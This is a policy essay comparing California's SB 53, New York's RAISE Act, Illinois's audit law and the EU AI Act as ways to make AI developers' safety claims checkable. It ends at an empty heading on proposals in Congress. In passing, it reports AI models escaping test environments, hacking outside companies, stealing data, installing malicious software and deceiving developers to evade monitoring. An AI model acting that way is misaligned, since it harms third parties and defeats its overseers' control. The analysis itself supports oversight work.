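# Enforceable disclosure standards for AI safety claims, and who should set them

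## What a safety claim is and what makes a disclosure rule enforceable

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish statements about how dangerous those models are and how well their safeguards work, and they mostly decide for themselves what evidence to include. A disclosure standard would replace that discretion with a common rule on what developers must disclose, in what form, when, to whom and with what supporting evidence. California passed an early law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025.

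The case for a disclosure rule starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of them reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" in other areas. A reader who doubts these claims has little to examine beyond the tests and scores that OpenAI chose to publish. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, raises the more basic problem that no outsider can confirm that the system a developer tested is the one people are using, or that the record of the tests is complete. Some outsiders test models before release, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows, but they work with the versions and access that the developer gives them.

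Readers can miss weaknesses in the evidence for a safety claim. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, which also saw non-public material, judged the evidence in the report inadequate for that conclusion. A survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, and Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere. A claim can therefore be true but poorly supported, and a disclosure rule has to address the evidence for it.

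### Claims and decisions

A safety claim is a published assertion about how dangerous, controllable or well protected an AI model is. This definition follows *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which is about papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but takes many of its examples from company documents. Under its definition, only normative statements are safety claims, such as the statement that a model is safe enough or adequately protected. A descriptive statement, such as that a model scored 90 per cent on a test, does not count.

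In practice, the border between a bare number and a safety claim is blurry. One of their own examples, the statement that a model refuses 94 per cent of the harmful prompts in a public test set, looks like a bare number. Under their decision rule, it becomes part of a safety claim once its authors rely on it to argue that a model should be released, that a threshold was or was not crossed, or that safeguards are adequate.

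Vishwarupe and colleagues list six categories of claim, and developers' documents from 2026 contain examples of all six or of closely related claims. The simplest is the dangerous-capability claim, such as OpenAI's report that two of the GPT-5.6 models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not, in its tests, carry out a complete attack on a hardened target unaided. A threshold claim compares such a result with a level that the developer set in advance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its scheme. The system card for the next version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), placed one model at the High level for self-improvement and its sibling below it. A threshold claim can also leave the answer open, as when OpenAI announced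 in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a weaker claim than finding that they are present.

Claims that safeguards are adequate concern the protections around a model, while residual-risk claims concern the danger that remains once those protections are in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, through eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also asserts in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. These assertions come close, respectively, to the two remaining categories, which are claims that a model lacks some capability under a stated testing regime and claims that the testing was good enough to rely on.

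The category matters because each kind of claim needs different evidence. To check a refusal rate, an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rubric, the method of judging answers and the exact version of the model. To check a developer's report that a red team (a group it asked to attack the model) found no dangerous help with biological weapons, an outsider needs the test protocol and the reason for the threshold. Developers almost never publish either, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. They call the general pattern an "evidential inversion", meaning that the more a claim matters, the less of its evidence outsiders can see. Their ranking is a judgement based on transparency surveys, not a count of individual claims.

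A safety decision is a developer's choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model in view of its risks. Release attracts the most attention, but Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack capabilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A safety claim also doesn't determine the decision that follows. GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. A standard that covered only claims would require the company to report the crossing but not its reasons for releasing the model.

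### The documents that carry claims

A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and is the source of the High and Critical levels.

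A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018 for documenting single models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the wider version, which rests on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Current cards cover many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on training data, internal use, capabilities in each risk category, threat modelling and safeguards.

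An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused, or come close to causing, serious harm. Under SB 53, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must provide considerably more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must report the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective action and a root-cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

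### The seven parts of an enforceable standard

Disclosure rules are much older than AI, and scholars have already identified their main parts. *International Transparency*, a chapter of Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's book *Full Disclosure* (2007), identifies five elements common to international accounting rules, disease surveillance and the labelling of genetically modified food: a purpose, specified disclosers, a scope of information, a structure and vehicle for that information, and an enforcement mechanism. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of bills on labelling AI-generated content, lists similar elements: who must do what, how, when, and what happens if they do not.

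For safety claims, the enforcement element needs dividing further because a statement such as "the risk is low" is a judgement. A rule has to specify what would make that judgement wrong and who may check it. The rule then has seven parts: whom it covers, what they must disclose, when, to whom, how to determine whether a statement is false or incomplete, who checks, and what the penalty is.

Whether a disclosure rule covers a developer usually depends on computing power and money. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and singles out those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*. Such thresholds become outdated, and a developer could train a small but dangerous model that falls below them, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would add a trigger based on dangerous capabilities. In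 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want officials to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

Developers will disclose only the safety claim if a rule requires nothing more. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require a statement of scope: which version of the system the developer tested, in what environment, with which components running, and with what uncertainty. Otherwise, a sound result for a test version may reveal little about the product on sale.

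Whether anyone can act on a disclosure depends on when it is made. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters did not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own report of August 2026, four months after it had ended.

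Publishing the evidence for a claim lets anyone test it, but some evidence, such as a detailed protocol for eliciting help with weapons, is dangerous to make public. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks of internal use to a state emergency office.

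The test for falsity is probably the hardest part of a disclosure rule to write. SB 53 forbids, in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. The wording resembles that of securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. It is less clear whose judgement should replace the investor's for a system card. Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026, but neither rating can be shown to be false unless a rule ties those words to some observable difference. The rule also needs a separate test for incompleteness, since METR's complaint about the February report was mainly that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

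A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's claims and practices by an outside body that can see non-public evidence. Without that access, a checker sees no more evidence than any other reader of the system card.

Penalties vary widely, and *AI Watermarking* found a few bills that specified none. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares two laws. Breaching the EU AI Act's transparency provisions can cost a company €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, while breaching AB 2013, a California law on training data, costs at most $2,500 per violation. The paper argues that a developer may rationally break the California law, because an honest disclosure could expose it to far more costly copyright or privacy claims. The argument concerns training data, but a developer that fears lawsuits over an unsafe release would face a similar calculation.

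A hypothetical case shows how much each part matters. Suppose a company called Harrow announces that its new model poses a low risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon, although some of its own tests gave worrying results. A law requires developers to disclose the evidence for such claims, but it has only six of the seven parts.

| Missing part | What Harrow can do |
|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | The law applies to "major developers" without defining them, and Harrow denies being one. |
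| What they disclose | Harrow publishes the words "low risk" and no test results. |
| When | Harrow publishes the results two years after release. |
| To whom | Harrow shows the results to a few customers who have signed confidentiality agreements. |
| Test of falsity or incompleteness | The worrying results come out, and Harrow replies that "low" was its honest opinion. |
| Who checks | Harrow leaves the worrying results out of its filing, and nobody outside has the access to notice. |
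| Penalty | A regulator establishes that the statement was false, and Harrow carries on as before. |

### Disclosure standards and performance standards

A disclosure standard could have all seven parts and still let a dangerous model go on sale, because it governs only what a developer must say about the model. Rules about how safe the model must be are performance standards. OpenAI's plain statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level is what a disclosure standard requires. Under a performance standard, someone would have to decide whether a model at that level may be released to the public, and with what protections. Conversely, Anthropic's February report might have failed a disclosure standard even though METR agreed that the risk was very low.

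Weil, Graham and Fung write in *Targeting Transparency* that governments tend to require disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Their example is the calorie count on American menus, which is meant to change what diners order and what restaurants serve. This mechanism is an awkward fit for catastrophic risk, because the victims of a misused model may never have been its customers and so can't protect themselves by choosing differently, as diners can. Disclosure of safety evidence therefore has to work largely through officials, investors and business customers who are willing to act on it.

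NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, places the burden on developers to prove that their systems perform as claimed. It considers both voluntary certification by an independent body and licensing, which would make certification a condition of release. Critics told the agency that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. A disclosure standard can exist without licensing, although no agency can sensibly license a model without first obtaining evidence about it.

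A statute can give an agency the power to set any kind of standard without requiring it to do so. If the statute provides that the agency *may* write disclosure rules, the agency can leave that power unused for years without breaking the law. If it provides that the agency *shall* write them by a certain date, others can hold the agency to that duty, sometimes in court.

There are four main positions on who should set a standard for safety claims. The first is that developers should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government verifies what they say. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, want California to carry out this approach well. The second is that a public authority should write the standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator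 in the Commerce Department. A third group would rely on industry bodies and private auditors. Frontier developers must in any case hire private auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House. A fourth group opposes compulsory disclosure, arguing that it would burden developers, especially smaller ones, and produce documents that comply with the rule but reveal little.

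## The view that developers should write the rules and the law should hold them to their word

The case for leaving safety rules to developers starts from how quickly methods of testing AI models for danger change. Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that evaluation methods go out of date within months, which would make rigid government standards "especially counterproductive". If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, a year later that test might no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic expected agreement on proper standards to take months or years. In the meantime, a law could require each developer to write down how it handles serious risks, publish the document and follow it.

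Developers also know their own models best. Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A regulator that wrote detailed rules today would probably have to copy the companies' current practice, and would be slower than the companies to update the rules when that practice improved.

On this view, the main benefit is that later laws would be better informed. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while governments that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Compulsory disclosure should ease the dilemma because it produces evidence while the science matures. If several developers published how they test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and one method kept catching dangers that the others missed, a later law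 could require that method. The argument also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Most leading developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks by 2025, but Anthropic argued that companies could withdraw these disclosures as their models became more powerful, and that a statute would prevent this. It also wanted the law to forbid a developer from lying about whether it was following its own framework. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who exposed the lie, and officials could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. A company also can't easily complain that a rule is unworkable if it wrote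 the rule itself.

### From the California Report to SB 53

The California Report of June 2025 was the first to outline a "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. It came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues noted that the tobacco industry had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation later quoted that passage in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) to criticize SB 53, the law that grew out of the report.

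Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025. It would have applied only to the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. It would also publish a system card with each release. The developer would certify its own compliance, a much weaker check than Bommasani and colleagues had in mind.

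Two days later, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he had expanded SB 53 along the lines of the California Report. A version from that month would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

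By September, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement from the bill. The committee's analysis of 11 September lists this among many changes they made in response to opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models in internal use, and would send the state confidential summaries instead. The committee observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

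In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) welcomed SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Singer then led the larger group that wrote *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), a guide to implementing such laws. The group considers SB 53 insufficient and wants California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

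Some of the people behind these documents have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie guide, now works at Anthropic. Another writer of the guide has joined the state office that receives developers' reports. These moves are a reason to look closely at how much verification the law contains, though they don't make the argument wrong.

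### What SB 53 settles and what it leaves to developers

SB 53 itself defines which companies it covers, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer, and most of the demanding duties fall on this group. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue total includes affiliates. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

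The law's subject is catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The danger must be that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
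- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that a model provides doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere.

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework on ten topics. These include the capability levels it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum. The developer therefore decides which capabilities to test for, how to test for them and what results would be worrying. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

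The framework also shapes the transparency report, which is due at or before release and can take the form of a system card. Every frontier developer must give basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their own frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish the tests themselves. A modified model needs a new report only if the change is substantial, and developers describe in their frameworks how they decide that.

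Developers may also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers send their summaries of the risks of internal use only to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify the office in writing. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

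Developers cannot set their own deadlines for reporting incidents. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control over a model, but in both cases only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

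*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If an escape injures nobody and causes no catastrophe, SB 53 requires a report only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could treat many serious escapes as outside this definition.

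The law's ban on false or misleading statements applies to every frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and to large developers' statements about following their frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that is both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. In the hypothetical case of Harrow, the company could not avoid liability merely by insisting that "low risk" was its honest opinion. A court would still have to decide whether that opinion was reasonable. Because the statute does not define a sound risk assessment, the court might well look to what other developers do.

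SB 53 is weakest on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. The law relies mainly on employees instead. Staff responsible for managing critical safety risks can report a breach of the law, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own superiors. Developers may not retaliate against them for doing so, and staff can sue if a developer does.

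Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under that clause.

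### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. As Americans for Responsible Innovation described it that November, the bill required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It was therefore partly a performance standard. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one that omits the rule against releasing unreasonably dangerous models. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the changes were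 meant to align the act with many of California's provisions.

New York created an office with rulemaking power, which California lacks. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may adopt regulations to implement the act. The office might be able to specify how detailed a framework has to be without waiting for the legislature, but because it is authorised to adopt regulations "as needed", it can decide whether to do so.

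Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of the other two states. The act also regulates the auditors' access, the retention of records and the publication of results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency enforce it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, and private individuals cannot sue under it.

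| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay means that no American developer will have to undergo a state-mandated audit of this kind before 2028. Even then, who will carry out the audits is unclear. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. California's lawmakers had the same worry when they proposed to wait until 2030.

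A compliance audit is also inherently limited when the company has written many of the rules it must follow. The auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, but may have nothing to find if the developer never promised the test.

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in all three states. Other legislatures are considering the same model. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS sees signs of a consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. There is much less agreement on what the frameworks should contain.

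### Objections and replies

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to explain what they are doing without requiring them to prove that it works. The statute does not define an adequate risk assessment, require particular test methods, or forbid the release of a model that fails the developer's own tests. The article rates SB 53 at 1.75 out of 5 against four principles for overseeing AI. That score deserves little weight, because one of the principles concerns training data, which the law was never meant to regulate. The gaps in the statute are real, although a developer whose framework promises not to release a model that fails its tests would break the law by releasing it.

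Anthropic's point about outdated tests partly answers this criticism, because it is a good reason not to write a test method into a statute. It is a weaker reason to leave the method to developers, since an agency with rulemaking power could also revise its rules as the science changed. New York's office shows that a state can create such an agency while keeping the rest of California's approach. Supporters of developer-written rules therefore also have to show that an agency would be too slow or know too little. Singer and colleagues' point about expertise supports the second claim, but the shortage is not permanent, because governments can hire experts and require access to evidence.

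The Stanford article also doubts that disclosure changes behaviour, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutritional labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to prevent a disaster, but not that it achieves nothing, since nobody knows how companies would have behaved without it. For catastrophic risks, though, even occasional failures may be too many, and the article concludes that disclosure needs performance standards and real enforcement alongside it.

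Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a developer can rewrite its own rules. SB 53 does not stop a company that considers catastrophic risk unimportant from publishing a framework that does almost nothing about it. A company that has made a stronger commitment can drop it by publishing an updated policy. Under the 30-day rule, the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect.

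Supporters can reply that the public can at least see when a developer weakens a promise, because the developer has to publish the new text and justify it. A false justification could also break the law. Anthropic expects published frameworks to help the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, so a company that abandoned a safeguard would risk its reputation. The protection this offers depends on whether customers, investors or legislators react.

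The penalty may also encourage developers to promise less. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, while a developer that never made the promise owes nothing. A commitment to withhold a model that reaches a stated score is easy to break and easy to prove broken, unlike a commitment to take "appropriate" measures. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California has yet to make. It may be the most important of them, because without some minimum, enforcement could reward developers for making vague commitments.

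Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims, but the statute gives those bodies few tools to do so. The fault lies more in the law California passed than in the idea behind it, because the California Report recommended independent verification and an earlier version of the bill included it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audits as part of a broader shift away from relying on developers' own reports.

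Another objection is that a federal law should not copy SB 53 unchanged. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated law fairly easily, while amending a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees it is needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore argues that a federal version would have to let an agency change which developers the law covers and what they must report. The group argues that the federal version would also need emergency powers, since SB 53 does not itself require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk that it has found in a model already in use. Anthropic offered its proposal for both federal and state use, and accepted that officials should periodically review the thresholds. Singer and colleagues claim only that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy.

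California has already begun to move away from this approach. On 18 November 2026, the Governor's office published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Supporters of SB 53 could see this as their plan working, with a light law followed by better-informed rules. It is hard to tell whether evidence gathered under SB 53 had much influence on the recommendations. The Office of Emergency Services helped with them and may have drawn on developers' confidential reports, but its first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

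## The view that a public authority should write the standard

In a letter to the US Senate dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations called for a federal law under which "the government, not AI companies" would set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed. Two months later, California's Governor recommended state-written baseline standards.

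In its letter, the coalition accepts that voluntary agreements have made frontier development more visible, but argues that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. It says that neither lawmakers nor the public have any real insight into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The coalition also wants compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

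Incidents from that summer support the complaint. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies some months before without anyone noticing. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data in one break-in and installed malicious software in another.

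Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered any of this if the developers had kept quiet. That may be too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. The Anthropic break-ins are better evidence for their claim, because the public learned of them only after the company chose to look and then to publish.

Supporters also want an outside rule because of competition. A developer that delays a release because of a worrying test result loses ground to rivals that don't delay, and it can amend a framework it wrote itself. Unlike disclosure alone, a common standard would impose the same delay on every company it covers.

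### The case for compulsory audits before release

Freedman and Hadfield compare AI developers with aircraft makers and drug companies. Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, and a drug company does not have the final say on whether its trial results justify approval. The companies have too much at stake, so outsiders make these decisions before the product reaches the public.

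The timing matters more for frontier models than for most products. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. A penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late for the victims, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. SB 53 requires the transparency report at or before release, so the public may not see the evidence for a safety claim until the day the model is released.

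An audit also needs a standard to check against, and a company's own rules may leave the auditor few violations to find. Harrow, the hypothetical company, called its model "low risk" despite worrying test results. An auditor could find that claim false if a public authority had decided which tests developers must run, how hard they must try to draw out dangerous behaviour and what results rule out the words "low risk". Supporters therefore tend to ask for public standards and compulsory audits together.

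The comparison with aircraft is weak because engineers understand how wings fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. An authority that fixed a pass mark now might certify dangerous models and give the public false confidence. Supporters can reply that aviation regulators also started with immature science, and that a compulsory standard gives companies a reason to pay for better science. This reply is stronger for standards of evidence than for limits on risk. METR could tell that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, even though nobody has settled how much misalignment risk is acceptable. An authority could similarly require adequate evidence before it knew enough to set a maximum level of risk.

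### The European Union's standard

The European Union has come closest to putting this view into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models and imposes extra duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

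Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are too general for a developer to know what to write in a report. The Commission therefore had thirteen independent experts draft a code of practice, with input from more than a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that governs safety claims.

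Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk and then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

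The model report has to cover, among other things:

- the model's capabilities and how the developer intends it to behave;
- why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold;
- how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision;
- the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
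- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

SB 53 requires much less. A Californian transparency report summarizes a developer's assessments and their results, while the European report must also justify the safety decision. The requirement to state when the reasoning would fail is especially useful because it makes the developer supply part of the test for whether its claim is false. If a company writes that its safeguards are adequate as long as outsiders cannot bypass them within a certain time, and somebody bypasses them sooner, the AI Office has a specific statement to act on. The random samples make it harder for developers to present only flattering results.

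The code still lets each developer define the level of risk it will accept, although the developer must justify that level to the AI Office. The European standard is therefore much stricter about what a developer must disclose than about how safe a model must be. Most of what developers disclose also stays confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the code would only partly address the coalition's complaint about what the public can see.

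The AI Office's powers are much broader than those of California's Office of Emergency Services. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, and obtain access through the model's programming interface or its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. It would not have to prove that anyone came to harm.

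Under the Act, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the power to fine on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026 the fining power was four months old, too new to judge by the fines it had produced. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A developer can start selling a model once it has sent its report, so if the AI Office finds the report unconvincing, it has to act after the model is already on sale.

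One objection to public rules is that they go out of date. CSIS says the EU, for example, "scrambled to modify" the AI Act to cover generative models, which the original proposal had not addressed. Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues more generally in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

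The final Act largely avoids the rigid standards that Anthropic warned about. It requires testing that reflects the state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. The detailed instructions are in the code, which the AI Office can have revised without amending the Act, and the Commission can change the computing threshold. However, developers and the Commission may disagree about what the state of the art is, and the developers will often know more about it.

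### The proposals in Congress

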